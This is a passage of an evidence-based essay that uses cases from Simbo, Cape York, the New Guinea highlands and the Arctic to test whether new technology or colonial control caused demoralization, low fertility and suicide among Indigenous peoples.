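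Health workers then gave penicillin to everyone on Tabar, and fertility rose dramatically. Penicillin cured the gonorrhoea but had no effect on other possible causes of low fertility, such as malaria, tuberculosis, the abolition of ceremonies and colonial rule, so the rise is strong evidence that gonorrhoea had been keeping fertility low. The result shows that gonorrhoea alone could make an island look as if its people had given up on having children, though it does not prove what happened on Simbo seventy years earlier.

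A comparison within the Solomons supports the same conclusion. On Malaita and Guadalcanal, birth rates stayed high throughout the contact period. Szreter reports Bayliss-Smith's explanation that both islands had a strict rule of virgin marriage, whereas Simbo and Vella Lavella allowed much more sexual freedom, so an infection from visiting ships could spread widely among young women. The comparison is imperfect because the raiding that Rivers described was characteristic of Simbo and its neighbours, so Malaita and Guadalcanal may have had less to lose when the British banned it.

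### Births fell before the ban

The dates are a more serious problem for Rivers. The British and their local allies had stopped most head-hunting only a few years before he arrived in 1908, and a few warriors who rejected the new order took the area's last heads that same year. The middle generation in his table had mostly finished having children by then, so most of them must have married well before the ban, when raiding was at its height. Yet 46.1 per cent of their marriages were childless.

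According to Bayliss-Smith, the population began to decline, probably before 1850, and fell faster in the 1880s and 1890s. The end of head-hunting therefore cannot explain most of the decline. In the first decades of foreign trade, the islanders were building more war canoes and raiding more often, the activities that Rivers regarded as the source of their zest. This makes it hard to defend his explanation by suggesting that they began to lose interest in life during those decades.

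Even in 1908, life on Simbo had probably not lost its interest. Hviding and Berg describe people who still worshipped their ancestors every day and arranged for the visitors to speak with a ghost through a medium. Hocart thought his best informant, a chief's son named Ziruviri, would have ranked high among the learned if he had been European. After a month on the island, Rivers reported that the people were very reticent and had at first been very suspicious. Naval gunboats had punished communities in the area only a few years earlier, and a visitor could easily have mistaken the islanders' wariness for apathy.

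Rivers wrote his essay fourteen years after the fieldwork, after treating British officers for shell shock during the First World War. According to the University of Cambridge's *Rivers beyond Regeneration*, Bayliss-Smith thinks this experience shaped Rivers's view of Melanesia, and that Rivers came to see the people of Simbo as victims of a similar trauma. In a chapter titled "Colonialism as Shell Shock", Bayliss-Smith argues that Rivers's interest in neurosis and the unconscious distorted his reading of good data. Bayliss-Smith finds it ironic that Rivers, a medical doctor, "almost completely overlooked disease".

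The essay also has the prejudices of its time. Rivers called Melanesians a "lowly" people, thought them especially liable to die from suggestion, and wrote that the mass repatriation of islanders who had worked for years in Australia and elsewhere had pushed them back into "savagery". He expected officials and missionaries to plan the Melanesians' recovery. But on some points he was more critical of his own society than many of his contemporaries were. He rejected the excuse that Melanesians had already been dying out because of faults in their own culture, and he condemned shipping islanders to Australia as labourers as one of civilization's worst crimes.

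### Could despair have made people sicker?

Rivers also thought that loss of interest made illness deadlier, which is harder to test than his claim about births. Later researchers have mostly explained deaths in the region without this idea. In 1930 the anthropologist Ian Hogbin suggested that a state of mind that "acquiesces in extinction" was making disease deadlier on Ontong Java, a remote atoll north of the main Solomon Islands. Ulijaszek's *Population Change, Social Reproduction and Local Understandings of Fertility in Melanesia* summarizes a reanalysis by Bayliss-Smith, who found that introduced infections, particularly malaria, were largely enough to explain the atoll's decline. The population reached its lowest point in 1939 and was approaching its nineteenth-century size by 1986, partly because of malaria control in the 1960s.

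Simbo's population recovered too, from about the middle of the twentieth century, without a return to head-hunting. Ulijaszek attributes the recovery largely to medical care that reduced deaths. Christianity, Rivers's preferred substitute for head-hunting, could in principle have restored people's interest in life, but the population kept falling for decades after Methodist missionaries reached the western Solomons in 1902. *Population, Reproduction and Fertility in Melanesia* points out that populations elsewhere in the region also grew rapidly, despite some observers' predictions of extinction.

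The archaeologist Chris Gosden found that communities in western New Britain responded to a steep population decline in the 1880s and 1890s by founding new villages and taking up new crops and technologies.

The historian Judith Bennett partly defends Rivers in *The Ethnographic Experiment* (2014), which also contains Bayliss-Smith's chapter. According to Rachel E. Smith's review of the book, Bennett stresses that Rivers recognized several causes of the decline, including disease and alcohol. She also thinks that suggestion may have contributed more to illness than people who sharply separate mind and body are ready to accept. Her first point is fair, because Rivers never denied that infections killed people. Her argument about suggestion is plausible, since a patient who has lost hope may stop eating, and dispirited neighbours may not nurse the sick. But Rivers relied on European residents'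 stories and gave no case records, so his essay cannot show how often this happened or how many deaths it added.

Low fertility may also have caused the loss of interest in life. On an island where nearly half of marriages produced no children, people had good reason to be gloomy about the future. Rivers observed low spirits and low fertility in the same few months, so he could not tell which had come first.

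His account of the ban is still valuable because it shows how a government can disrupt work, feasting and worship by forbidding what looked like a separate custom. This disruption may well have demoralized people on Simbo after 1900. But the evidence suggests that demoralization did not cause most of the fall in births, and whether it raised the death rate is an open question.

### What a low birth rate reveals

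European experts made a similar mistake about their own countries, attributing low birth rates to a lack of will to have children and giving too little weight to disease. Szreter recounts that in 1920s Germany, doctors widely accepted that sexually transmitted infections caused about half of all childlessness among couples. Public debate still focused on couples who chose to have no children, and blamed the supposed selfishness of women who lived in luxury. In France, officials campaigned against abortion and paid little attention to the gonorrhoea that soldiers had brought home to their wives.

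Births can fall because couples cannot conceive, because husbands and wives live apart, or because people want fewer children. Ulijaszek links the low birth rate among the Purari of southern New Guinea in the early twentieth century to plantation recruiters who took the men away. Only the last reason has much to do with what people want, and even people who want fewer children may have practical motives. In Perelik, a village in the Manus Islands, fertility fell considerably in the late twentieth century, while Perelik people who had moved to towns kept having large families. Researchers suggest that villagers used more family planning because they were short of land, whereas townspeople with salaries could afford more children.

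Low fertility is therefore weak evidence of lost purpose without separate evidence of what people wanted and why, and HackerNoon's essay gives none for the countries it names. Even the family size people say they want can depend on their fertility. Szreter describes research in East Africa, where infections had made many couples infertile. After penicillin became available in the mid-twentieth century, people there began to want larger families.

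## Steel axes among the Yir Yoront and the Siane

Governments stopped the Crow from counting coups and the people of Simbo from head-hunting, so neither case reveals much about what a better tool does by itself. Two studies of steel axes provide better evidence. On Cape York in northern Australia, an anthropologist thought that axes from a mission were helping to destroy a whole culture. In the highlands of New Guinea, men used the time they saved with steel axes for bigger weddings and wars.

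### The stone axe on Cape York

The Yir Yoront are an Aboriginal people whose country lies around the mouths of the Coleman and Mitchell rivers, on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula (About the North, *Yir-Yoront*). The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked with them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935, when many of them still lived by hunting and gathering. His essay *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952) became a classic account of how a new technology can upset a society.

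Only men made and owned stone axes. They cut the handles from local wood, but the stone for the heads came from quarries about 400 miles to the south and reached the coast through a long chain of trading partners. In return, Yir Yoront men sent spears tipped with stingray barbs south. Partners met at large dry-season initiation gatherings, where a man might try to get a year's supply of axe heads.

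Women needed an axe for everyday jobs such as cutting firewood, and had to borrow one from a male relative. Younger men borrowed from older men. Men also owned the spears and fire-making sticks, but women never borrowed those. In Sharp's view, the axe therefore stood for the authority of men over women and of the old over the young, and every loan reminded people of that authority.

### Axes from the missionaries

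Anglican missionaries gave out steel axes at Christmas parties and other festivals, and sometimes as pay for a short job. The axes went to women, young men and even children as well as to senior men. A woman called a steel axe "my" axe, which she never said of a stone one. An old man might own only a stone axe and have to ask to borrow a steel one from his wife or son. Sharp described a "revolutionary confusion of sex, age, and kinship roles", but he also noted that women and boys readily accepted the freedom they gained.

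HackerNoon's essay predicts that a society's most skilled people lose heart because something outdoes them. The older Yir Yoront men instead lost standing because they lost their monopoly on axes. According to Sharp, people used the steel axe for little more than they had used the stone one, and it did not raise their standard of living. A missionary who gave stone axes to wives and sons would probably have caused much the same trouble, while one who gave steel axes only to senior men might have strengthened their position.

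Steel axes also made people depend on the mission that supplied them. A man who wanted a stone axe had relied on a partner he knew and on his own skill. To get a steel axe from the mission, he had to be lucky or impress the staff as one of the "better" Aboriginal people, by a standard his companions did not share. Some older men remembered how harshly whites had behaved and avoided the mission, so they could not get axes there.

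At the mission, whites also gave orders to whole groups at once, which almost nobody did in Yir Yoront society. The Yir Yoront had no chiefs, and most people ranked above some of their companions and below others. If a white employer put an Aboriginal man in charge of a mixed group digging post holes, the people ranked below him worked while those above him slept.

Trading partnerships weakened because a partner who could get steel elsewhere had less reason to defer to anyone. Some men prostituted their wives to near strangers for axes and other goods. With less to trade, people found the big gatherings less exciting, and Sharp thought that life had become less interesting. Rivers had written much the same about Simbo, but there officials had banned the central institution, whereas among the Yir Yoront people had less reason to attend. The decline in trade may also have deepened the dependency,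 because as partners dropped out, a man who wanted nothing to do with the mission would have found stone axe heads harder to get.

People in South America were also drawn to steel axes. The anthropologist Alfred Métraux's 1959 essay *The Revolution of the Ax* describes farmers there who had felled large trees by slowly burning through the trunk. Steel axes transformed their working year, and some groups came to depend on the outsiders who supplied them.

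### An object without a myth

Sharp thought the steel axe did its worst damage to people's beliefs. The Yir Yoront held that ancestral beings had established the whole world at the beginning of time, and that life in the present should copy it. Each clan had totems, which were animals, objects and activities linked to it by myth. These beliefs could block even a useful invention. The Yir Yoront knew that tribes 45 miles to the north had bark canoes and that the materials grew locally, but they still clung to logs to cross rivers full of crocodiles because their own ancestors had had no canoe.

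The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. Whites were pale like ghosts, and ghosts were totems of a clan named for a corpse, so people assigned whites and their goods to that clan. A steel axe was both an axe and a white good, and no myth explained which clan should have it. Sharp believed that such puzzles would multiply until people suspected that the myths were wrong. He forecast the collapse of Yir Yoront culture and perhaps the extinction of the people. He thought he had already seen the result among Aboriginal groups to the south, where, he wrote, "Apathy reigns."

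### What happened to the forecast

The anthropologist John Taylor set out to test this forecast in 1968 at Edward River, now called Pormpuraaw, where Anglicans had founded a mission in 1938. About 280 people lived there, many from groups Sharp had studied. Most of the Yir Yoront had settled 65 kilometres to the south at Kowanyama, but Taylor (1984) argues in *Of acts and axes* that Edward River is a fair test because Sharp used "Yir Yoront" as a convenient label for several groups with a common culture.

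Christianity seems not to have replaced the old beliefs, even though the missionaries had baptized some 270 people by 1967. Church attendance fell sharply after the Queensland government took over the settlement that year. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that children and adults alike could name their main totems without hesitation, and that he could match totemic sites to Sharp's maps. The men still owned the axes, and the women had to borrow them.

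People had accounted for the newcomers by adding to their myths. In one story, two brothers set fire to a huge grass shelter during an initiation. The sleepers who jumped out first, unburnt, were white people, and those the fire charred became Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. In another story, God took back the guns and pencils he had lent their ancestors and let them keep their spears. Many people identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a being from their own myths who lived in the sky.

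They also did not feel they had to explain everything themselves. When Taylor asked about feral pigs, a man told him that a myth about them must exist somewhere and probably belonged to a white man. When alcohol caused trouble, people said they did not know how to use it because they did not yet have the story for it.

They also invented a ceremony, the "house opening", that allowed another family to move into a house after a death. By custom, people abandoned a shelter when someone died, which was easy with palm thatch but impractical once the government built permanent houses. The ceremony combined a feast, dancing in the style of the Torres Strait Islands and scenes from the old initiation dances. It is a clear example of what Sahlins called the indigenization of modernity.

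Taylor thinks that Sharp overestimated how much the myths had to cover. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people. If every clan had as many, there would have been some 5,000 in all, enough to cover the known world and leave no place for anything new. Taylor found no lists nearly as long, although he did not ask members of that clan. He concluded that totems were mainly labels for mythical events at particular places, and that they justified a clan's claim to its land. Steel axes would threaten totems with that purpose much less than they would threaten a system that had to account for everything.

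Some practices did end. People held the last initiation ceremony at the settlement in 1946, and they gave up the rites for increasing wild foods once the store supplied most of what they ate. By 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in a killing. Sharp had expected people to become demoralized because they would lose their beliefs. Serious social harm did follow, but a collapse of belief cannot have caused it, because people still held their beliefs.

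Dependency also lasted, and by the time of Taylor's study people relied on the authorities for far more than axes. Taylor found that the people of Edward River still could not run the settlement without outside managers, although government policy was to turn it into an ordinary country town. He thought residents had adapted to the managers in a way that preserved some of their own values but also made the managers permanent.

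Yir Yoront was still one of the main languages at Kowanyama when Taylor wrote. In 2009 Australia's Federal Court, with Queensland's consent, recognized the native title of the Kowanyama people, who include the Yir Yoront. Australian law requires native title claimants to show a continuing connection to their land under traditional laws and customs, which a people whose culture had collapsed as Sharp predicted could hardly have done.

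### Guns, cattle and missions

Sharp warned that steel axes had arrived with so many other changes that nobody could separate all their effects. This warning is easy to forget because the example has become so famous. He also used the axe partly as a symbol of European goods in general.

Violence came long before the mission. In 1864 ten stockmen driving 250 cattle up the peninsula shot at least 30 Aboriginal people who opposed them at the Mitchell River. According to Taylor, Sharp's informants did not remember the event 70 years later. In the 1880s cattle stations began taking up land around the lower Mitchell. Further expansion along the coast largely stopped after an 1897 law allowed Queensland to set aside a long strip of land as Aboriginal reserves. Anglicans opened the Mitchell River mission in 1904, decades before Sharp arrived.

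Aboriginal people on the cattle stations and on the reserve both had steel tools. Those on the stations had lost control of their country, while many on the reserve still lived on their own land in the 1930s. Sharp described the station group as "broken" and the reserve group as "still lively". The comparison is rough, but if axes had been the main cause of the damage, the two groups should have been in a more similar state.

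Loss of land explains the difference better than Sharp's theory would, although the southern groups had also been exposed to more violence and had lived with whites for longer. Sharp would say that the southerners were at a later stage of the same process, having absorbed more foreign goods than their myths could explain. But Taylor found that by 1968 the people of Edward River had European houses, clothes, food and firearms, and their myths had expanded to explain them.

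The effects of mission control are harder to separate from those of the axe, because the missionaries who supplied the axes also told people how to live. After 1938 the staff at Edward River insisted on immediate Christian burial and suppressed the customary violence over grievances and sorcery. Taylor does not trace the origins of the drinking and homicide he saw there. But he was describing the settlement's problems in 1988, more than fifty years after Sharp watched the steel axes arrive, and by then people had lived for decades in a settlement run by outsiders.

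### Steel without settlers

The Siane, gardeners in the New Guinea highlands, provide a cleaner test. *Axe Makers of the Wahgi* (Burton 1984) reports that people throughout the highlands used stone axes daily before 1933 and often traded them in ceremonial exchanges. The first European expeditions crossed Siane country in 1933. Few Europeans came back before 1945, but steel axes kept arriving through exchanges with neighbouring peoples. Most Siane therefore had steel for about twelve years without a mission, a resident official or any loss of land.

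The anthropologist Richard Salisbury lived among the Siane in 1952 and 1953. In his thesis, *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea* (Salisbury-Rowswell, 1957), he estimated how men divided their time before and after steel axes replaced stone ones. The thesis later grew into his book *From Stone to Steel* (1962).

| Men's activity | Share of time with stone | Share of time with steel |
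|---|---|---|
| Gardening, building and other subsistence work | 81% | 50% |
| Ceremonies, court cases and fighting | 6% | 18% |
| Visiting friends individually | 3% | 6% |
| Government work, mission services and football | 0% | 17% |
| Sickness and time at home | 10% | 10% |

The figures for steel come from three months of observing a sample of men in one village, and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. Salisbury estimated the figures for stone from what men told him. They said that clearing and fencing a garden had once taken three or four times as long, so he raised the work needed for each garden from 10–15 days to 30–45. The men may have remembered the work as taking longer than it did, but even a much smaller saving would have freed a good deal of time.

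Steel axes saved Siane women no time. Women's tools did not change, and Salisbury estimated that they spent about 80 per cent of their time on subsistence work both before and after steel arrived. The benefits went to the men, who had already been using stone axes.

More than half of the men's saved time had gone into activities that Europeans introduced, especially government work, some of which was compulsory. But these activities barely existed before 1945, so men must have used the time differently before then. They planted only slightly more land. Weddings that had once involved the couple's close kin and one or two leaders now drew whole villages. In three large wars in one valley between 1938 and 1945, attackers burned villages and drove out clans. Salisbury's histories recorded only four such burnings in the previous 25 years.

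Leaders known as "big men" gained the most. They had the widest contacts outside their own villages, so they received the first steel axes and large numbers of the shells used in marriage payments. A big man needed only one axe for work. He gave others away in ceremonies or lent them to less important men, and eventually nearly every man had one. Meanwhile, the extra shells drove up the price of brides and pigs, and the big men handled larger payments. Salisbury compared their growing wealth to that of entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution.

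He saw little sign of anomie, the distress that follows when shared standards break down. The Siane had at first taken the white explorers for spirits of the dead, much as people on Cape York linked whites with ghosts. Some collected discarded tin lids and killed pigs, hoping the lids would turn into shells. When this hadn't happened after some weeks, they concluded that the explorers were men.

The Siane weren't typical even of their own region. In 1947 people in a neighbouring area followed a prophet who promised that stones kept in a guarded house would become shells and sticks would become rifles. The boom also did harm, because war was one of the valued pursuits on which men spent their free time. Fighting peaked in late 1944, just as a dysentery epidemic struck, and some villages lost up to a fifth of their men. Several local leaders then asked the Europeans to intervene, and many people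 welcomed the peace that followed.

### Why the outcomes differed

The most obvious difference is who handed out the axes. On Cape York the mission bypassed older men, while the first Siane axes went through leaders. These leaders also got the axes through exchanges they understood, and could value them by their own standards. In 1930, near Siane country, a prospector offered a man a steel axe for a pig. The man refused it but eagerly accepted a strip of small shells.

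Yet distribution cannot be the whole explanation, because young Siane men later got steel directly from whites too. From 1950 some went to the coast as labourers for 18 months at a time and came home with boxes of goods. Salisbury recorded that one typical nineteen-year-old gave away a little over half of his goods by value, mostly to senior men and in-laws, including all three of his steel axes. The things he kept included a machete, a football and some clothes.

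The elders could insist on this because young men needed their help. Between marriage and death, a man with two children had to hand over about 28 large pearl shells and more than 30 other valuables, most of them before he turned 30. No young man could raise that much alone. The elders' authority rested on their control of these payments, so it could survive their losing control of axes. Sharp may have overestimated how far older men on Cape York depended on their axes. Taylor found that the marriage system there had changed little after 35 years, and that wives were still borrowing their husbands' axes or had started doing so again.

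The Siane also had a use for almost any amount of spare time and wealth. Families needed only so much food, but a bigger ceremony always brought a clan more prestige. Salisbury tracked what people wanted from him in return for food and services. *From Stone to Steel* reports that groups with the least European contact took 58 per cent of their payment in ceremonial valuables, compared with 24 per cent among those with the most. Once people had a certain amount of valuables, they wanted fewer and moved on to luxuries such as tobacco, then to tools and cash. Salisbury concluded that people first used new wealth to gain power and only later to live more comfortably.

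By contrast, Sharp wrote that the Yir Yoront spent any time they saved on sleep, "an art they had thoroughly mastered". This joke is weak evidence that they had nothing better to do. Sharp reported no measurements of how they spent their time, and because they hunted and gathered and cleared no gardens, an axe probably saved them much less work than it saved the Siane. The Yir Yoront had a rich ceremonial life, but men also traded for stone axe heads at the largest gatherings, so steel axes weakened one reason to attend. The Siane, however, could use the new axes as gifts in their ceremonies.

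Salisbury expected money to threaten this arrangement more than steel had. The Siane treated a pound note as a valuable, suitable for a marriage payment, and a shilling as a small luxury. Most men kept the two separate, but returned labourers had learned on the coast that one could be changed for the other. Some came to Salisbury, embarrassed, to change a pound note for shillings because they had run out of small gifts for departing visitors.

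## Rifles, settlement and suicide in the Arctic

Inuit live along the Arctic coasts of Alaska, Canada and Greenland, and the related Yup'ik live mainly in south-western Alaska. Most of them hunted with guns for decades before governments took charge of their daily lives. This makes the Arctic a much longer test than the Siane, who had steel for only about twelve years before officials arrived. If being outdone by better tools causes despair, as in HackerNoon's story of the hunter and the rifle, suicide should have risen after the rifles came. If losing control causes it, the rise should have come later, after governments moved families into settlements and took over schooling and medicine.

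### Rifles, then settlements

West Greenlanders were using guns by about 1800. Whaling crews traded rifles to the Iñupiat, the Inuit of northern Alaska, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Guns became common somewhat later on the Yup'ik coast, which fewer ships visited. Hunters in most of the Canadian Arctic had rifles by the 1920s. Outboard motors became common around mid-century. Snowmobiles spread through Alaska and Canada in the 1960s and replaced most working dog teams within about a decade, although many hunters in northern and eastern Greenland kept their dog sleds.

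Close government control therefore came long after the rifle but at about the same time as the snowmobile. Hicks, Bjerregaard and Berman describe in *The Transition from the Historical Inuit Suicide Pattern to the Present* how governments across the Arctic disrupted Inuit life from the 1950s onwards, a process they call "active colonialism at the community level". Canadian officials sent many children to residential schools, and by the early 1970s nearly all Inuit in Canada lived in permanent settlements. Some families moved for housing or medical care, others to be near their children or because officials pressed them to. Medical teams took people with tuberculosis to southern hospitals, often for a year or more.

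Denmark began an intensive modernization programme in Greenland in the 1950s and moved people from small settlements into towns. In Alaska, missions and the federal government had run boarding schools for Native children since the early 1900s. Many village teenagers still had to leave home for high school until the state agreed in 1976 to build schools in the villages.

### When suicide rose

The social scientist Jack Hicks has done much of the research on the earlier record. In *Statistical data on death by suicide by Nunavut Inuit, 1920 to 2014*, Hicks (2015) searched police files from Canada's Northwest Territories, which then included what is now Nunavut, and found 25 suicides by Canadian Inuit between 1920 and 1945. That is a rate of roughly 20 per 100,000 people a year. Fifteen involved adults in intense physical or mental distress that nobody could treat, such as depression after going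 blind, and only one of the 25 involved a young person. Elders in the community of Igloolik remembered suicide happening "once in a long while", for example after a long illness or years of beatings.

One study contradicts this picture. The anthropologist Asen Balikci reported in 1960 that a group of about 120 Inuit at Pelly Bay had lost 35 people to suicide in fifty years, a rate of 575 per 100,000 a year. Hicks discounts this figure for good reasons. A missionary who had lived with the group since 1936, spoke its language and published a detailed study of its population recorded far fewer suicides. Police files also have no record of the most dramatic case.

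The modern rise looks very different from anything in these records. Greenland's early range in the table comes from *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023).

| Population | Early rate per 100,000 a year | Rate after the rise | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Natives | Below the non-Native rate in the 1950s | About 40, after almost tripling in the late 1960s and early 1970s | 48.5 in 2014–2023 |
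| Greenland Inuit | 0–3.5 in 1901–1960 | 120.5 in 1985–1989 | 81.3 in 2015–2018 |
| Nunavut Inuit | 9.7 in 1968–1972 | 120.3 in 2000–2004 | 109.2 in 2010–2014 |

Nunavut's early figure is based on only five deaths, and no comparable records exist for 1946 to 1966. The Alaskan figures cover all Alaska Natives, including peoples who are neither Inuit nor Yup'ik. But no plausible correction would account for the difference between 9.7 and 120.

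The newest figures show no general recovery. In Alaska, the 2024 suicide rate was 51.8 per 100,000 among American Indian and Alaska Native residents and 24.8 among white residents, according to the Alaska Department of Health's *Alaska Suicide, Suicide Attempt, and Crisis Contact Center Data Summaries* (2026). *Youth Suicides in Alaska, 2016–2025* (Fitting, Hannigan and Prater, 2026) reports rates among Alaskans aged 10 to 18 of 47 per 100,000 for Alaska Native youth and 9 for white youth. Greenland's age-standardized rate is 71.3, almost ten times Denmark's, according to the editorial *Beyond geopolitics* (2026).

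Nunavut's health department recorded 38 suicide incidents in 2025, according to *Nunavut's reported suicide attempts in 2025 tied for second-worst year on record* (Koblensky Varela, 2026). The department does not separate attempts from deaths and warns against reading the number as a death count. But its figure for 2013 is 45, the same as the coroner's count of Inuit suicides that year, so most of the recorded incidents may be deaths.

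This history is strong evidence against the rifle as a cause of the rise in suicide. Hunters in Greenland had guns about a century before hunters in much of the Canadian Arctic, yet suicide rose in all three regions within roughly twenty years of the 1960s. A defender of the HackerNoon argument could say that the rifle's effects emerged slowly, in the hunters' children and grandchildren, but then the delay would have to be several generations longer in Greenland than in Canada.

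### The old hunters and their grandchildren

Age provides a second test. If people despair because something has outdone the skills they live by, the worst affected should be adults who have spent years mastering those skills. In Nunavut between 1999 and 2003, however, the suicide rate was about 35 times as high among people aged 15 to 24 (457.7 per 100,000) as among those aged 55 and over (13.2 per 100,000). The older group included people who had grown up on the land and seen snowmobiles replace their dogs, while the younger group had always lived with snowmobiles.

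Greenland had a similar pattern. Seidler and colleagues found that youth suicide began to rise with the generation born in the 1950s and more than quadrupled in the generations that followed. CTV News' *Research tracks Inuit modernization with suicide* summarizes Hicks's conclusion that rates climbed in northern Alaska in the 1960s, Greenland in the 1970s and Nunavut in the 1980s, in each case with the first generation born in towns.

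This does not entirely rule out the loss of skill and standing as a cause. Hicks suggests that change left some parents unsure of their roles and unable to offer their children convincing models. A father could survive losing his place as a provider while his son grew up with no such place to aim for. Scripter argues that, for surgeons, other good activities do not replace the one they have built their lives on. That argument would then apply less to people who lose a skill than to their children, who never get the chance to depend on it.

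*A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* (Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of a study of all 120 suicides by Inuit in the territory from 2003 to 2006. The researchers interviewed relatives and friends, read medical records, and compared each person who died with a living person of the same age, sex and community. According to Hicks's summary of the results, those who died were more likely to have suffered childhood abuse, to have relatives with major depression or a history of suicide, and to have had depression or alcohol or cannabis dependence in their last six months.

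Researchers find much the same risks in other populations. These risks explain who was most vulnerable within a community, but they cannot fully explain why Nunavut's suicide rate was nearly ten times Canada's. The study matched people who had died by suicide with living people from the same community, so it could not measure the effect of anything that affected the whole community, such as resettlement or the arrival of snowmobiles. The living people also had high rates of mental health problems, which suggests causes that reached well beyond particular families.

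Inuit who talked about suicide with the psychologist Michael Kral mostly described personal troubles. For *Unikkaartuit*, a study of what suicide means to Inuit, researchers interviewed fifty people aged 14 to 94 in two Nunavut communities and surveyed 63 students. People connected suicide most closely with romantic and family problems, loneliness and anger. In a companion study of the same title, people said that well-being came from family, talking to one another, and Inuit values and practices. They saw most of the changes in their communities as bad, and spoke of generations living apart, drug use and poverty. The suicide study interprets these troubles as effects of colonization and rapid social change. Family breakdown is a plausible link between a government policy of the 1950s and a teenager's despair in the 1990s.

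Poverty is another cause, and it persists. Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents Inuit in Canada, treats economic equality as part of suicide prevention. Its *National Inuit Suicide Prevention Strategy* (2016) reports that the median income of non-Indigenous people in the Inuit homeland is $60,000 higher than that of Inuit there. A young Inuk can therefore see that outsiders hold the well-paid jobs in the same small town.

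### What the order of events can show

Hicks and colleagues used the fall in tuberculosis to date the start of close government control in each region, because treatment was one of the first services governments brought. Tuberculosis fell first in Alaska, then in Greenland and last in the eastern Canadian Arctic. Suicide later rose in the same order. Young, Revich and Soininen's *Suicide in circumpolar regions* (2015) gives the same sequence and adds that each later rise was more severe than the one before.

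The match is suggestive, but three regions can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated events would reach them in the same order one time in six. Roads, television, alcohol and snowmobiles may also have arrived in roughly this order. Tuberculosis itself obviously did not protect anyone from despair, and is only a marker for everything that arrived with the nurses.

Of the changes that arrived together, snowmobiles are the hardest to separate from settlement. Families who lived in town had to travel farther to hunt, and snowmobiles let men with jobs get out and back in a weekend. In Canada's Baffin region, now called Qikiqtani, police and officials shot some hunters' dogs, so those men could not choose between dogs and a snowmobile. The Canadian government apologized for the killings in 2019. East Greenland offers a partial check. Dog sleds stayed in use there, yet the suicide rate reached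 around 300 per 100,000 in the late 1990s, the highest in Greenland. Snowmobiles were therefore not necessary for the rise in suicide, though they may have contributed to it elsewhere.

Alcohol probably did a good deal of harm, mainly to people who grew up around heavy drinking. Seidler and colleagues report that Greenlanders who often experienced alcohol problems at home as children, or who suffered sexual abuse, had up to four times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts. People born between 1970 and 1989 grew up when drinking was at its highest, and had very high rates of childhood adversity and suicide. Drinking at the time of death explains less. In Nunavut's first decade or so, just over a quarter of the coroner's samples from people who died by suicide contained alcohol.

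Hicks and colleagues combine these causes in a sequence in which governments disrupted families, some parents drank or became violent, and their children carried the damage into adolescence. The social work professors Frank Tester and Paule McNicoll had blamed "colonial relations of ruling" more directly. Hicks and colleagues object that this does not explain why some people under colonial rule die by suicide and most do not. Their own account does explain this, but it is harder to test by timing. A cause that takes fifteen or twenty years to have its effect could date from almost any point in the 1950s or 1960s, when schools, settlements, alcohol and motors were all spreading.

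In the Alaska Public Media report *Study finds disturbing trend in mortality rate in Kusilvak Census Area* (2017), Ray Daw, then head of behavioural health for the Yukon-Kuskokwim region, where most people are Yup'ik, linked present despair to boarding schools and to epidemics two generations earlier. Boarding schools took control away from families, but an epidemic can orphan children without anyone taking power from their parents.

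Around 2000, the suicide rate among Alaska Natives was 53 per 100,000 in rural areas and 14.5 in urban areas. In Nuuk, Greenland's capital, the rate was among the country's highest in the 1980s but has since fallen to about 60 per 100,000. If exposure to a more capable society were enough to cause despair, residents of Anchorage and Nuuk should be doing worst, because they deal every day with foreign technology and with people trained to use it. The pattern is difficult to reconcile with the idea that contact itself does the harm, even though these cities have better schools, clinics and job prospects, and people who move to cities may be healthier to begin with.

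The evidence for control also has gaps. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, and its suicide rate kept rising for another decade. Canada created Nunavut in 1999, with a government that Inuit voters would dominate, and the suicide rate there kept rising until about 2004. An immediate fall would have been surprising, because a new legislature cannot undo what happened in someone's childhood. Nunavut's rate among people aged 15 to 24 did fall to 277 in 2004–2008, but the rates for children aged 10 to 14 and adults aged 35 to 54 rose. In northern Quebec, the Cree have a much lower rate than their Inuit neighbours, although both peoples negotiated the same land settlement.

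Suicide rates in northern Alaska hint that money may help prevent suicide. The Alaska Native Tribal Health Consortium's *Alaska Native Injury Atlas* (2025) reports 43.2 suicides per 100,000 people a year on the Arctic Slope in 2014–2023, compared with 82.2 in the Northwest Arctic and 86.4 in Norton Sound. Iñupiat live in all three regions and use the same equipment, but the Arctic Slope's local government taxes a large oil field. Self-government alone cannot explain the difference, because the Northwest Arctic also has a borough government. However, the Arctic Slope rate is based on only 27 deaths.

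### Sahlins and the snowmobile

Marshall Sahlins used Arctic hunters to argue against despondency theory. In *Two or Three Things That I Know About Culture* (1999), he described it as the belief that capitalism would shatter Indigenous cultures and leave people "trapped in the aimless anomie of a cultural void". He quoted a 1930s anthropologist who supported the theory by citing Rivers on Melanesians dying of boredom. Sahlins thought that people rarely resist new technology as such, and that they want "their own cultural space in the global scheme of things". He called this the indigenization of modernity.

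Sahlins described an example from Alaska in *What Is Anthropological Enlightenment?*, another essay from 1999. Hunters there used wages and government payments to buy rifles, outboard motors and snowmobiles, which they used to catch seals, caribou and fish. They shared the meat among relatives and served it at feasts. Money from the outside economy thus supported relationships which that economy was supposed to destroy, and the families with the most cash were often those that hunted and gave away the most. The Siane had used steel axes similarly in their weddings. A hunter's skill still mattered when he had a better rifle, because he was the one who used it.

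Sahlins's account also explains why the people of Simbo could build more canoes once they had steel. A new tool helps people pursue an old purpose if they can afford it, are allowed to use it, and still decide what to use it for, but each of these conditions can fail.

Hunters with snowmobiles need money for fuel, parts and ammunition, and many Canadian Inuit earned it by selling sealskins. That market collapsed in the 1980s after campaigns in Europe against sealing. The hunters had used foreign trade for their own purposes, but people on another continent could still take away the income. In a 1996 report for the national Inuit organization, Marc Stevenson called the collapse the trigger for an unprecedented rise in suicide. He was probably wrong about the trigger, because Nunavut's suicide rate had already risen from 9.7 per 100,000 in 1968–1972 to 47.2 in 1979–1983, but losing the market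 could have made matters worse.

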